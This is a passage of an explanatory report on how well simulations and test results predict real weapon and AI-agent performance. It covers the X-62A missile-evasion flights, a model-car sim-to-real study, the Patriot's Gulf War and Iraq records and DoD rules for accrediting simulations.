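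The best agents moved on to more detailed simulations, and at least five reached the final stage, which was about half a dozen flights in late 2025. The crew took off, chose an agent and a scenario on a tablet, and let the agent fly. They took back control when the agent had dodged the missile, been hit or exceeded a safety limit.

The jet, the air and the forces on the crew were real, but the missile was simulated. Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026) confirms that the crew received a simulated missile warning. A computer determined whether the missile hit. Participants told Aerospace America that they wanted to know whether the agents could carry their simulated behaviour into flight, and they agreed that this was possible. They said the project was not meant to show that the agents avoided every missile, since escape was impossible in some scenarios.

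"Robust transfer" is therefore a claim about how the aircraft moved, not how often it survived. The evidence in the public accounts is mostly the participants' judgement. One pilot said the jet did what they expected for the most part, such as rolling upside down and pulling. In another case, to go left, an agent banked right and pushed the nose down, which made the crew float in their seats. Aerospace America does not report whether the agent had also done this in the simulator, so it is unclear whether the manoeuvre was a successful transfer or a point where simulation and flight disagreed.

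Lockheed Martin appears to have measured the match, because its announcement mentions algorithms that monitor how closely an agent reproduces its simulated performance, but it gives no values from them. It also says engineers recreated the agents' real behaviour in simulation, then sent updates back to the jet within hours. The Aviationist found it unclear whether the team had alternated between flights and retraining or completed each stage once. The difference affects how impressive the 100 test points are. If the agents stayed fixed throughout, every point tested the original simulation. If the team corrected the agents or the simulator after early flights, the later points tested an improved version, and "robust" may describe the project's final state.

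Shield AI's account and Lockheed Martin's claim can both be right. Missile evasion was probably easier to transfer from simulation to flight, because a simulated missile behaves as its programmers specified, while a gun shot depends on the precise position and movement of a second real aircraft.

### Real aircraft, simulated opponents

The December 2022 flights and Have Remy mixed live and virtual testing, which the US military calls live, virtual and constructive testing. Live means real people using real equipment, virtual means real people using simulators, and constructive means computer-controlled forces.

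In a typical test with a simulated missile, the jet's instruments measure its position and speed, and a computer steers the missile towards the jet. The computer sends the agent the information a sensor would have supplied, and the agent turns the real jet. This cycle repeats many times a second until the computer records a hit or a miss.

Flying a real aircraft against a simulated missile exposes the agent to real air, engine response and control delays, but it cannot reveal errors in the simulated missile. If the simulated missile turns more slowly than the real one, an agent might escape it in 80 percent of simulator runs and 79 percent of flights, but escape the real missile only 40 percent of the time.

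Much of the sensing also goes untested. Simulated warnings are always prompt and true unless testers program in delays and false alarms. A simulated opponent leaves no turbulent air behind it, and an aircraft can fly through the opponent without damage. The Aviationist notes that evading a real missile also involves decoys and jamming, but the public accounts of Have Remy describe only manoeuvres.

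| Test | The agent's aircraft | Opponent | How the agent located it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaDogfight, August 2020 | Simulated | Human pilot in a headset | Exact data from the simulator |
| First AI flights, December 2022 | Real | Simulated aircraft | Data from the simulation |
| Dogfights, September 2023 | Real | Crewed F-16 | Data link from the F-16 |
| Missile evasion, late 2025 | Real | Simulated missile | Simulated warning |
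| Intercepts, April 2026 | Real | Real T-38 jet | Infrared sensor on the X-62A |

None of these tests included a real shot, so none of them can validate a simulation's estimate of whether a weapon hits.

### Sensors and uncrewed aircraft

*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot, criticized the X-62A work for lacking real sensors, contested environments and uncooperative opponents. The April 2026 flights partly addressed the lack of real sensors. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* reports that an agent used live infrared data to intercept an airborne target.

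These were the 27 intercepts that Lockheed Martin announced in August. Each was meant to put the X-62A in a good position to attack, and ended before any weapon would be used. Neither account mentions the T-38 trying to escape or jam the sensor, and neither compares the intercepts with simulated ones. Sensing would also be harder in a dogfight. The War Zone points out that a nose radar covers only a cone ahead of the jet, and that a flat camera image does not directly give distance or closing speed.

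The X-62A work feeds into the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters. The Aviationist describes more basic flight results for these aircraft. By February 2026 the manufacturer Anduril had released a video of its YFQ-44A flying with an inert air-to-air missile. The video shows operators in a control room assigning the jet's tasks, which at this stage are things like taxiing, taking off, patrolling preset waypoints and landing.

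An inert missile adds weight and drag, so the flight could test predictions of how the jet handles with a weapon attached. The flight could not show whether the missile would hit its target or whether software would choose a good moment to fire.

The Aviationist expects autonomous missile evasion to come with a later generation of these jets. According to Defense One, a Lockheed Martin executive told reporters that Have Remy had shown how an uncrewed aircraft could do it. But Have Remy tested transfer to a modified F-16. An uncrewed jet has different weight, thrust and controls, so engineers would need to repeat the comparison on that aircraft, with no crew on board to take over when an agent exceeds a safety limit.

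### The same tests on a real track and a virtual one

Civilian researchers have published the kind of paired comparison missing from the accounts of the X-62A. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) ran the same driving tests on a one-sixteenth-scale electric car and on a simulation of it, which they call its digital twin. They built the virtual track from a photograph of the real 11-metre track and matched the simulated camera's height, field of view and frame rate to those of the real camera.

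The study used three types of lane-keeping network, each trained once on virtual driving and once on physical driving. All six networks completed 50 laps without leaving the track, so under normal conditions simulation and reality gave the same result for whether the car would stay on the road.

Stocco and colleagues then distorted the camera images while the cars drove, using 19 kinds of distortion, including blur, fog and changes in brightness, at five strengths each. With three types of network, that made 285 pairs of one-lap tests. They gave each lap a severity score from 0, for a clean lap, to 15, for a car that left the track at the start and did not recover.

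The two scores matched in 165 of the 285 pairs, or 58 percent. The physical car did worse in 76 pairs and the virtual car in 44.

The overall success rates were much closer. The virtual car completed 31 percent of its laps without leaving the track, and the physical car completed 28 percent. A validation test that compared only those totals would have overstated the simulation's accuracy, because the errors varied by type of distortion and partly cancelled out. Success fell from 40 percent in simulation to 16 percent on the real track when the distortion affected brightness, contrast or colour saturation, but rose from 67 to 78 percent when it reduced the image resolution.

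Checking only the steering commands would also have been misleading. In undistorted driving, the commands from the virtual and physical networks were statistically indistinguishable, yet the cars followed different paths. The physical car steered less smoothly, possibly because its images were noisier and its wheels took time to respond to commands.

The simulation could also be too pessimistic. In another 36 pairs, Stocco and colleagues added patterns designed to make the networks steer the wrong way. The virtual car did worse in 16 of these pairs and the physical car in none. Noise in the real images seems to have weakened the attack.

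They also looked for a way to decide which simulated successes to retest physically. They measured each network's uncertainty by running it repeatedly with random parts switched off and seeing how much its steering commands varied. Of 86 simulated successes, 25 failed on the physical track. Retesting only the 42 with higher uncertainty would have found 21 of those failures. A planner with few live trials could use a similar measure to choose what to fly first, though four of the 44 successes skipped here failed on the track.

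The 58 percent figure shouldn't be applied to weapons. The car travelled at no more than 5 km/h, with no traffic or opponent. Because the virtual and physical cars used separately trained networks, some of the disagreement may come from the networks rather than the simulation. Each condition was also tested for only one lap in each setting, so chance may account for some mismatches.

The difference between totals and individual cases is more likely to carry over, and it matters to a commander who approves one plan for one set of conditions. A weapons programme could publish the share of paired runs in which simulation and flight agreed under each condition, without revealing who won the dogfights.

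## How well have tests and models predicted combat?

Combat is the only test with a real enemy, but it produces poor data. On a test range, engineers know what they launched, film it with high-speed cameras and collect the wreckage. In a war, crews are busy defending themselves, wreckage falls into the sea or onto city streets, and governments classify the results.

The best-documented case is the Patriot, a US air-defence system that tracks targets by radar and fires guided missiles at them. Auditors, Congress and outside physicists studied its record in the 1991 Gulf War, and a Pentagon advisory board studied its record in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Patriot's software uses assumptions that engineers built in beforehand to classify each object it detects and predict where that object will be next, though it does not rank engagement plans. In each war, some of those assumptions proved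 wrong.

### How many Scuds did the Patriot stop?

In 1991 Iraq attacked Israel and Saudi Arabia with the Al-Hussein, a modified Soviet Scud ballistic missile. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999), a review by a panel of physicists, estimates that about 80 of the missiles came down in or near the two countries. Patriot crews fired at least one interceptor at about 44 of them.

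Estimates of how many engagements succeeded range from all to none. The panel recorded several, as did the House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile in the Gulf War* (1992). *Operation Desert Storm* (1992), a review by GAO, Congress's audit agency, gives another.

| Who made the estimate | Success | What they counted |
|---|---|---|
| US officials, during the war | 100% | Scuds destroyed |
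| Army, March 1991 | 96% | Overall success |
| Army, April 1992 | 59% | Warheads destroyed, plus Scuds diverted or weakened |
| Army, April 1992, high confidence only | 25% | Warheads destroyed |
| GAO, September 1992 | 9% | Warhead kills with strong evidence |
| Israeli officers, according to the analyst Reuven Pedatzur | One Scud, perhaps three | Warheads hit or damaged over Israel |
| Theodore Postol and George Lewis of MIT | None of 27 to 29 | Engagements that television crews filmed |

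GAO's 9 percent counts only the engagements with the strongest evidence that a Patriot destroyed a warhead, about four in all. Such evidence included searchers' reports of a Scud with holes from Patriot fragments. About seven more engagements had weaker evidence, such as radar data showing that a Patriot had come close. The Patriot may have destroyed other warheads without leaving proof, so the 9 percent is not a success rate.

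Proof was scarce partly because the Patriot had no built-in data recorder. According to GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), US commanders refused to use portable recorders because they feared the recorders would shut the system down. Crews could print radar data by pressing a button, but that was a lot to expect during a missile attack. Hildreth (1992), in *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness*, found such data for only about a fifth of the warhead kills that the Army claimed.

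The evidence on the ground was little better. *Operation Desert Storm* (Davis, 1992), testimony to Congress on GAO's behalf, describes a damage survey by one engineer who spent 24 days in Saudi Arabia. He reached the sites days or weeks after the impacts, often after someone had filled in the craters. His draft report covered about a third of the Saudi engagements. He assumed that a Patriot had destroyed the warhead unless someone found damage, although some units never looked for any.

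The Patriot's display was also misleading. It showed a probable kill when an interceptor detonated near the point where the computer expected the target to be. The House Committee reported that the computer would record a probable kill even if the fuse went off at up to six times the distance needed for a likely kill.

Some supposed signs of success also appeared when no Patriot had fired. Scuds still broke up in flight, and some of their warheads failed to explode. The Army would have counted a dud warhead as strong evidence of a kill if a Patriot had been nearby. A fair evaluation would have compared engaged Scuds with unengaged ones, as a drug trial compares treated and untreated patients.

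The two allies also defined success differently. The Patriot project manager counted an engagement as a success if the warhead was destroyed, disabled or knocked off course so that it landed outside the protected area. According to project officials, an Israeli assessment counted any explosion on the ground as a failure. An engagement that destroyed a Scud's warhead but left its fuel tank to explode in a street could therefore count as a success for one ally and a failure for the other.

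A Patriot had to detonate within roughly 5 to 10 metres of a Scud to have a good chance of destroying it, and Postol testified that most attempts shown in television footage missed by hundreds of metres. His critics replied that video takes only 30 frames a second and a Scud can travel tens of metres between frames, so a well-timed detonation may appear to be behind the Scud. Postol and Lewis allowed for this by counting a clear miss only when the gap was at least three times the distance the Scud moved between frames.

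GAO (1992) reported that experts from universities, industry and government considered the footage an unreliable way to count hits. Stein, Kantelis and Zimmerman, two of whom had ties to Raytheon, the Patriot's manufacturer, argued that the criteria for failure made success almost impossible. Sullivan and colleagues examined the objections in detail and rejected most of them, though one of the six doubted that the bright object in the videos was always the warhead. They also pointed out that the two sets of results cannot both be right. The Army's 59 percent success rate implies 18 failures in all 44 engagements, while Postol and Lewis found at least 26 failures in the filmed engagements alone.

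The evidence favours a low success rate for the Patriot, though the exact rate is unknown. In 1992 the Army said that the Patriot had worked but that it had no scientific proof, because it had been fighting a war rather than running a test range. That is a reasonable excuse for the missing data, but without that data the 59 percent figure can't validate a model.

Even an undisputed 59 percent would be hard to compare with a simulation, because it is the success rate for engagements, not single interceptors. Davis reported that crews typically fired two Patriots at each target. If the two had equal and independent chances, a 59 percent success rate per engagement would imply only 36 percent per interceptor. A model that predicted 59 percent for one interceptor would seem to match the combat result but would greatly overestimate the interceptor's chance of success.

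A later GAO review, *Operation Desert Storm* (1997), also found that many claims about the F-117 stealth aircraft, the Tomahawk cruise missile and laser-guided bombs were overstated, inconsistent with the data or impossible to verify. Defense One (2023) returned to the Patriot's false kill indicators in a commentary on how to judge the system in Ukraine. An interception rate from the war in Ukraine, or from the 2026 fighting with Iran, is useful for validation only if it comes with a definition of success, the number of interceptors fired, and evidence from someone other than the crew that fired them.

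### What the tests had covered

Before the war, the Patriot had done well in tests. According to Hildreth, the Army said that engineering tests of the PAC-2, the version designed to destroy missile warheads, were completely successful. *Patriot PAC-2 Development and Deployment in the Gulf War* (Sherman, 2003), a history based largely on interviews with the programme's managers, describes the testing. In September 1986, a Patriot intercepted a Lance missile, which resembled the Soviet SS-21. Engineers later tested the new fuse against targets at various angles and closing speeds, checked how the warhead's fragments spread, and ran the software with real hardware in the loop.

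These were sensible tests for the expected war, in which Soviet missiles would attack forces in Europe. The Al-Hussein was different because Iraqi engineers had cut its warhead to about a third of the original weight and lengthened its fuel tanks to double the range. Davis gives its speed as 6,500 to 7,200 feet per second, compared with 5,200 to 5,900 for the Soviet missile that the Patriot's designers had in mind. The Al-Hussein was also less stable and typically broke up as it re-entered the atmosphere.

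The Army knew roughly how fast the missile flew, and within a week of the invasion of Kuwait, it and its contractors had modified the software to engage missiles at that speed. The missile's breakup was much harder to handle. A Scud arrived as a warhead section followed by a stream of debris, and the warhead could then spiral as it fell. The House Committee reported that crews fired at least 45 percent of the war's 158 Patriots at debris or false targets.

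The tests may have accurately measured how the system performed against the targets they used. But a success rate against intact missiles is weak evidence of how often the system will pick out a warhead from falling debris, and more runs of the same tests would not have changed that.

### The clock at Dhahran

On February 25, 1991, a Scud hit a US Army barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot battery responsible for that area did not fire. GAO traced the failure to how its computer handled time.

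After the radar detects a possible Scud, the software calculates where the missile should be a moment later and examines only that part of the sky, called the range gate. If something is there, it confirms the track. The calculation uses the missile's speed and the time, which the computer counted in tenths of a second since it was switched on. Converting that count into seconds introduced a tiny error, because the computer could store only 24 binary digits. The error grew in proportion to running time:

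shift of the range gate ≈ clock error × target's speed

After one hour, the clock error was 0.0034 seconds and the gate was off by 7 metres. After 20 hours, the gate was off by 137 metres, enough for the system to lose a Scud. The Dhahran battery had been running for about 100 hours, so its clock was off by about a third of a second and its gate by 687 metres.

The fault had done little harm in the Patriot's original role. Engineers expected the system to fight aircraft flying at up to about 1,500 miles per hour and to move every few hours to avoid detection. Against a target at that speed, four hours of running would shift the gate by only about 9 metres. In the Gulf, the targets were faster and the batteries stayed in one place for days, and both changes increased the shift.

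A simulation that started from a freshly booted computer would have missed the fault no matter how many random attacks it included. One simulated attack after the computer had run for 100 hours could have exposed it. GAO says the Army ran an endurance test after the war.

The Army had received a warning in time. Israeli crews did use data recorders, and their data showed on February 11 that the gate had shifted by 20 percent after eight hours. Army officials assumed that other crews did not run their systems that long. They released corrected software on February 16, but did not work out how long a battery could run before it failed. On February 21 they told users that "very long run times" could cause a problem, without saying how long that was. Restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock. The new software reached Dhahran on February 26, the day after the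 attack.

### Iraq in 2003

Twelve years later, the Patriot did much better against missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reported that crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. Other sensors confirmed eight successes, and the board judged the ninth a probable success. None of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

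Nine successes in nine independent engagements would support a true success rate of at least 72 percent, with 95 percent confidence. If the ninth was a failure, the bound falls to 57 percent. The missiles were also easier targets in one important respect, because they were relatively slow and did not break up. The board noted, however, that their short range and the need to intercept them at high altitude, in case they carried chemical weapons, made the task harder.

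In the same campaign, Patriots fired on coalition aircraft in two incidents, killing three crew members. In a third incident, the crew of a US aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and attacked it. The board often lacked the data to establish exact causes, but it identified three general failings. The electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly, batteries received too little information from other radars, and the Patriot's largely automatic way of operating did not suit the conditions.

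Designers had built that automation for heavy missile attacks, and the Army had trained operators to trust it. In 30 days of war, the Patriots faced nine missiles amid about 41,000 coalition sorties. If the system mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile once in 10,000 sorties, a test with 100 missiles and 100 friendly aircraft would show no such mistake 99 times out of 100. Over Iraq, the same error rate would produce about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of the apparent missiles would be friendly aircraft.

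The weapon would be equally accurate in both settings. Only the traffic would differ, so a test has to reproduce the mix of traffic as well as the targets. Testers need simulation because no range can easily put up thousands of friendly flights. They will miss the danger if the simulation leaves out friendly aircraft.

Training exercises had predicted one of the failings well enough. The identification system had performed badly in many of them, but the Army went to war without fixing it. The board was puzzled that nobody had found the will to do so.

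### Test records as forecasts

A weapon's success rate in tests can fail to predict even whether it will do well or badly in combat. The PAC-2 passed its engineering tests against missiles and then struggled in combat in 1991. Its successor, the PAC-3, which destroys missiles by hitting them directly, did poorly in tests and then succeeded in combat. The Los Angeles Times (2002) reported that fewer than half of that year's PAC-3 tests had succeeded, which led the Army to delay full-scale production by at least a year. A few months later, according to the Arms Control Association, the PAC-3 accounted for two of the nine Iraqi missiles destroyed.

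Two successes in combat are too few to show that the tests were wrong, since a weapon that works half the time will succeed twice in a row one time in four. Engineers may also have fixed some of the faults before then. But test conditions are not a random sample of real attacks. Engineers looking for faults choose difficult conditions, which lowers the success rate, while people under pressure to show progress can choose easy ones, which raises it. A reader who sees only the percentage cannot tell how difficult the tests were.

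US homeland missile defence illustrates the problem with testing against easy targets. In about 2012 the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an advocacy group, quoted an official report that the system had shown "a limited capability against a simple threat". The system had failed both of its intercept tests in 2010. The center added that no test had been realistic, because none had required the interceptor to find its target among debris or decoys, which the Patriot had failed to do in 1991. This evidence is more than a decade old and does not show how well the system works now.

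### When the opponent adapts

Iraq probably did not intend its missiles to break up. An opponent that creates such difficulties on purpose is a harder problem, because it can look for whatever the defence handles worst.

Suppose a plan succeeds 85 percent of the time against one enemy tactic and 40 percent against another, and the enemy has used the first in nine out of ten past engagements. A model that represents both tactics correctly will predict an 80.5 percent success rate, and past combat will confirm it. If the enemy then switches entirely to the second tactic, the rate falls to 40 percent. The model's physics is still right, but its assumption about how often the enemy uses each tactic is now wrong. If the enemy invents a third tactic, the model may not provide any useful prediction of how the plan will perform against it.

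Unlike the weather, an enemy has a reason to change after losing. A plan's success therefore makes its past results a weaker guide to its future ones, and the most heavily used plans are likely to go out of date first. This reverses the optimizer's curse, in which a planner picks the option that the model overrates, because the enemy then picks the response that the model underrates.

How much harm this does depends on how quickly developers can update the model. The 1991 clock correction gives a rough idea of how long an update can take, although it was not a response to enemy adaptation. The Army released the new software five days after receiving the Israeli data, and it reached Dhahran ten days later. Army officials told GAO that delivery took that long because they had to arrange air and ground transport in wartime. The Army modified the Patriot's software six times during the conflict,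 and each change required crews to shut their systems down for at least an hour or two.

If model updates take 15 days and the enemy changes tactics every 30 days, the model is outdated half of the time. If plans succeed 85 percent of the time with a current model and 40 percent with an outdated one, the average success rate is about 63 percent. If the enemy changes tactics every 15 days, each update is already outdated when it arrives, and the average falls to 40 percent.

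Networks can now deliver software much faster than cargo aircraft could in 1991. But engineers first have to notice that results have changed, find out why, collect data on the new tactic and check the corrected model. Collecting data is likely to be the slowest part, because engineers have almost no relevant engagements to study after each change of tactics. Even after ten straight successes against the new tactic, they could be 95 percent confident only that the success rate is at least 74 percent. A team that skips the checks can keep pace with the enemy, but only by using an unvalidated model.

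Sullivan and colleagues recommended treating combat as an extension of testing by sending technical staff to war with complex weapons to record their performance, with no duty to operate them. The Israeli recordings support the idea, since they revealed the clock fault two weeks before it killed anyone.

### Where predictions held up

The clock fault was also predictable. The error grew linearly with running time, so a 20 percent shift after eight hours meant a 50 percent shift after about 20 hours, when the system would lose its target. GAO made that calculation after the attack, but anyone with the Israeli data could have made it beforehand, and it would have given crews a clear limit on running time.

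Simple physics also worked for falling objects. Postol and Lewis timed the leading bright object's fall to the ground in several videos. Sullivan and colleagues compared these times with calculations based on weight, shape and air resistance, and found that the objects fell as a warhead should. A warhead falls from 11 kilometres in roughly 10 seconds, while an empty fuel tank takes 25 to 50. The same physics was less useful to the Patriot when a Scud broke up, because the software could not predict the broken missile's complicated path well.

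The F-22 tests, in which engineers compared the aircraft's response with a model while it manoeuvred, had similar advantages. The forces on an aircraft follow well-understood laws, the aircraft changes little from one flight to the next, and its instruments supply a lot of data. The 2003 missile engagements had some of these advantages. The missiles stayed in one piece, and the Army had spent 12 years improving the Patriot after 1991. But these engagements are weaker evidence for modelling because the Defense Science Board's public summary gives no predicted success rate to compare with the result.

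An engagement plan usually combines predictions about physics with predictions about enemy behavior. Flight data can establish whether a drone can reach an area with its remaining battery, but not whether the defenders will be where they were last week. A single success rate for the whole plan doesn't show how much of the plan depends on each kind of prediction.

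## Who decides that a weapon simulation is good enough?

In the US armed forces, an organization or official called an accreditation authority decides whether people may rely on a simulation. Each approval covers one stated use. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.61* (2024) requires the statement of use to describe the kind of problem, how analysts will apply the model and what type of output they want.

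A drone simulation accredited for estimating how often the drone reaches its search area would need separate accreditation for ranking attack plans. Ranking is the more demanding use because the plan that scores highest is likely to be one the simulation overrates, a problem known as the optimizer's curse.

Several organizations share the job of validating the parts of a simulation. Each service has the final say on models of its own forces, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency leads on terrain. The Defense Intelligence Agency has the final say on models of foreign forces. This is sensible because the agency studies those forces, but it can check the models only against what intelligence officers believe about the real forces.

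### How a simulation gets into an operational test

The most detailed public rules apply when a simulation supplies results that would otherwise require a live test. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.102* (2024) covers operational tests and live-fire tests, which examine how well a system survives attack and how much damage its weapons do. It lists digital twins among the models that need accreditation.

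Suppose the makers of a drone want simulated flights to count towards its operational test, because no range has enough enemy radars. The programme manager, who runs the purchase, sets up a working group and schedules the flights that will supply validation data. The service's operational test agency writes an accreditation plan, which must state at the start how much error is acceptable. The plan might require the simulated drone to arrive within 20 seconds of the real one and to detect a vehicle at a distance within 10 percent of the real drone's. The manual sets no such thresholds, so whether the simulation is accepted depends largely on the ones the agency chooses.

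The model's manager then writes a validation plan that lists the conditions testers will vary and any they will leave out that could affect the result. Testers fly the drone and compare the flights with the simulation, but they cannot validate the model with data that engineers used to build or tune it. The manager has to estimate both sampling error and model error in the report. The test agency then decides whether to accredit the simulation, normally before the runs that will count.

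The Pentagon's office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) supervises this process for programmes on its oversight list. It approves the overall simulation strategy, receives validation plans at least 30 days ahead, and analyses the results independently. It does not accredit the simulation, but it can waive the rule that accreditation must come first.

This arrangement keeps the decision away from the programme manager, who has an obvious interest in seeing the system pass. But the manager still controls the schedule and resources for validation flights, and the test agency belongs to the same service that is buying the weapon. DOT&E is the main check from outside the service. (The legal review of a new weapon is a separate process.)

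The rules are more flexible where live data do not exist. Testers may validate a model piece by piece, extrapolate from physical laws, compare it with a more detailed model or ask experts to review it. The Department of Defense warns that missing live data may prevent accreditation in some conditions. It also lets analysts use rough estimates to quantify uncertainty. For an enemy radar that nobody has tested against, the resulting number is largely a guess, and readers of the final report would need to know that.

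When several models run together, the working group has to validate the connections between them as well as each model. One accredited model might output a drone's altitude above sea level while another takes height above the ground as input, and the combined simulation would then fly the drone into a hill or far above it.

### Plan generators and planning tools

A companion document, the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It focuses on supervised learning, in which software learns from labelled examples such as pictures of vehicles. The December 2024 version did not apply to reinforcement learning or generative AI, which the Department planned to add once test procedures for them matured.

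Those are two of the main methods of generating engagement plans. A weapon that uses them is still subject to operational testing under more general rules, but the exclusion leaves testers without procedures written for the part of the system that produces the plans. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) addresses the difficulties of testing systems with little or no human operator involvement, though it deals with the earlier, developmental stage.

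For the AI the manual does cover, testers keep an independent set of test data that the developers never see, and it must include examples unlike the training data. This useful safeguard could also work for a plan generator. Testers could hold back a set of scenarios, including some with unfamiliar terrain or tactics, and check how the top-ranked plans perform in a simulator that the developers have not used.

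The general instruction applies to models that support the Department's decisions, so a simulator that scores plans for a commander before a mission should have accreditation for that purpose. However, the detailed manual on simulation covers only results that feed into operational and live-fire evaluation. For other uses, each part of the Department can adapt the process to the importance and risk of the decision. Any accreditation would cover the simulator's use on a type of problem, not the score it gives a particular plan.

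### From the 2022 survey to the current rules

DOT&E published an assessment of digital twins in July 2022. It oversaw 243 programmes at the time and had details on 195 of them. About 7 percent were building or planning a twin, or roughly 14 programmes if the percentage refers to those 195. None had used a twin for operational or live-fire evaluation.

One reason the office gave was that evaluators need models of the threat and the surroundings as well as the weapon. DOT&E proposed a "test, predict, refine" loop, in which live results improve the model, the model predicts the results of the next test, and engineers correct whatever it got wrong.

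DOT&E's *Publications* page still listed the assessment in July 2026, but its figures describe the situation four years earlier. Since then, the 2024 manual has made the loop a requirement, and the two Pentagon offices responsible for developmental and operational testing have jointly produced the Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation for T&E Guidebook* (2025), which covers how to develop, use and accredit simulations.

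DOT&E's *2025 Annual Report* prioritizes accrediting simulations, which it says can extend evaluations beyond the combat scenarios that live tests can cover. In its 2025 account of test resources, DOT&E says that safety, security, cost and logistics limit live testing, and that investment in simulation should "augment live events". These plans for wider use don't show that any particular digital twin has been accredited.

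GAO, Congress's auditor, has pushed in the same direction, recommending that testing policy require repeated rounds of testing, including with digital twins, and involve testers in planning how to buy a weapon. The Department agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. According to GAO, the recommendation on early involvement, which would give testers a say in the use of twins and access to them, was still open in March 2026, although the Department planned to revise its policies. Early involvement matters because a programme that signs its contract before consulting testers may not have bought access to the contractor's model.

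### The F-35's simulated battles

The Joint Simulation Environment, built to test the F-35 fighter, became part of an operational evaluation. It simulates a type of aircraft and its opponents, so it is not a digital twin of one jet. Schmidt and Guertin (2026) explain in *The Pentagon's Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma* that it was needed for combat scenarios too expensive or too dangerous to run on an open range.

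The project's developers underestimated how hard it would be to represent the physics, match real-world data and connect the parts, and they did not fully understand what a credible environment required. They eventually abandoned the original design and started again. The second version succeeded, and its results helped the F-35 programme move to full-rate production.

By then, manufacturers had already built more than 1,000 aircraft under a series of smaller approvals. Engineers could still correct any faults that testers found, but the corrections cost more than they would have earlier. If a fault needs a new part, every aircraft already built needs the repair, so finding it after 1,000 aircraft instead of 20 means 980 more repairs. Pilots may also have been flying with the fault in the meantime.

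Schmidt and Guertin, both former directors of DOT&E, call the finished environment a "gold standard" for validated simulation. They are well placed to judge, but their account gives no figures for how closely the simulated F-35 matched the real one. It is therefore better evidence that a simulation can win official acceptance than that this one is accurate.

The case also shows that accreditation may have limited power to delay a purchase. The armed forces kept buying aircraft while the simulation was unfinished, so they had spent much of the money before anyone decided whether the simulation was good enough. A software update that takes a week to write leaves far less time for that decision.

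### When the software keeps changing

Accreditation records have to identify which version of the model the authority approved. This works for a simulation that changes once a year, but a true digital twin changes whenever new data arrive from the weapon, possibly after every flight, so its approval starts to go out of date almost immediately.

Engineers can solve part of the problem by using the data in the right order. They record the twin's prediction before a flight, compare it with the result afterward, and only then update the twin with the new data. Each flight can then fairly test the existing version before it helps improve the next one. If engineers update the twin before comparing, they break the rule against validating a model with the data used to fit it.

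The weapon's software changes too. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the German research institute fortiss, describes a "lifecycle paradox" in which armed forces buy hardware over decades, while software may need patches every few weeks and AI models may need updates within hours. A team that releases software weekly would produce about four new versions during the 30 days that DOT&E has to review a validation plan.

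Small risks accumulate over many updates. Suppose each weekly update has a 2 percent chance of introducing a serious fault. If the updates are independent, the chance of at least one such fault in a year is

1 − 0.98⁵² ≈ 65 percent

If automated tests catch four out of five of these faults, the chance that at least one gets through falls to about 19 percent. That is a large improvement, and no human team could repeat thousands of checks every week. But the remaining faults are likely to be the ones nobody wrote a test for.

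The rules for AI-enabled systems already call for testing to continue after a weapon enters service. Under the 2024 manual, programmes need to track software and data versions, decide in advance what will trigger a new operational test, and watch for data drift (a growing difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it receives in use). Testers also have to support ways to return to an earlier version if a new one behaves badly.

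Schmidt and Guertin want to make testing part of writing the software. Every change to the code would automatically trigger tests for new faults and security weaknesses, some of them with real hardware in the loop. A small group of users would try the update in controlled conditions, with the option of undoing it quickly. They also propose a permanent network of linked simulators, so testers could examine a drone, a missile battery and a command ship together.

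Linked tests are needed because an update to one system can disrupt another. In an experiment under the Navy's Project Overmatch, over-the-air updates delivered a new capability to users quickly, but checking that it worked with other systems on a large scale was slow and complicated.

Automated tests also depend on good measures. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, warns that technical measures of an AI system may not directly reflect how well it performs in operations. For example, an update might raise the share of vehicles that a drone identifies correctly from 96 to 98 percent but add two seconds to each identification. The update would pass an automated test of accuracy, even if the drone now flies past some vehicles before it finishes identifying them. CNAS recommends that programme offices keep revising their measures with testers and operators.

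In their white paper, Sofia and colleagues propose a similar loop for Europe, drawing on methods from cars, manufacturing, space and energy. Their timetable sets a baseline for adversarial testing in 2026–2027, followed by incremental certification in 2027–2029 and trials under realistic operating conditions in 2029–2030. Incremental certification would let an authority approve changes without restarting the process. Stocco, a co-author, found in model-car experiments that simulated and physical results often disagreed. Sofia and colleagues accept that civilian methods still need validation under attack and in contested conditions. They also have an interest in the proposal, since fortiss offers itself as a technical partner for the work.

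Incremental certification depends on knowing what an update can affect. Engineers who change the colour of a map display can reasonably keep the earlier evidence about the drone's range. But if they retrain the neural network that identifies targets, its behaviour may change in situations unrelated to the reason for retraining. An authority that treats both as small updates would save time on the retrained network but accept a risk it hasn't measured.

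### A smaller test office

On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a reorganization of DOT&E that cut it to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior executive, about half its previous strength. He also ended its contractor support. His memorandum said that an internal review had found redundant and nonessential functions that got in the way of fielding systems quickly. According to Schmidt and Guertin, Pentagon leaders have also argued that a leaner staff forces innovation.

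If DOT&E still oversaw the 243 programmes it had in 2022, 46 people would have more than five programmes each, even if all of them worked on oversight. The office has continued to operate, issuing an annual report for 2025 and an updated oversight list dated May 14, 2026. The list identifies the programmes the office is responsible for, but it doesn't show how thoroughly the remaining staff examine each one.

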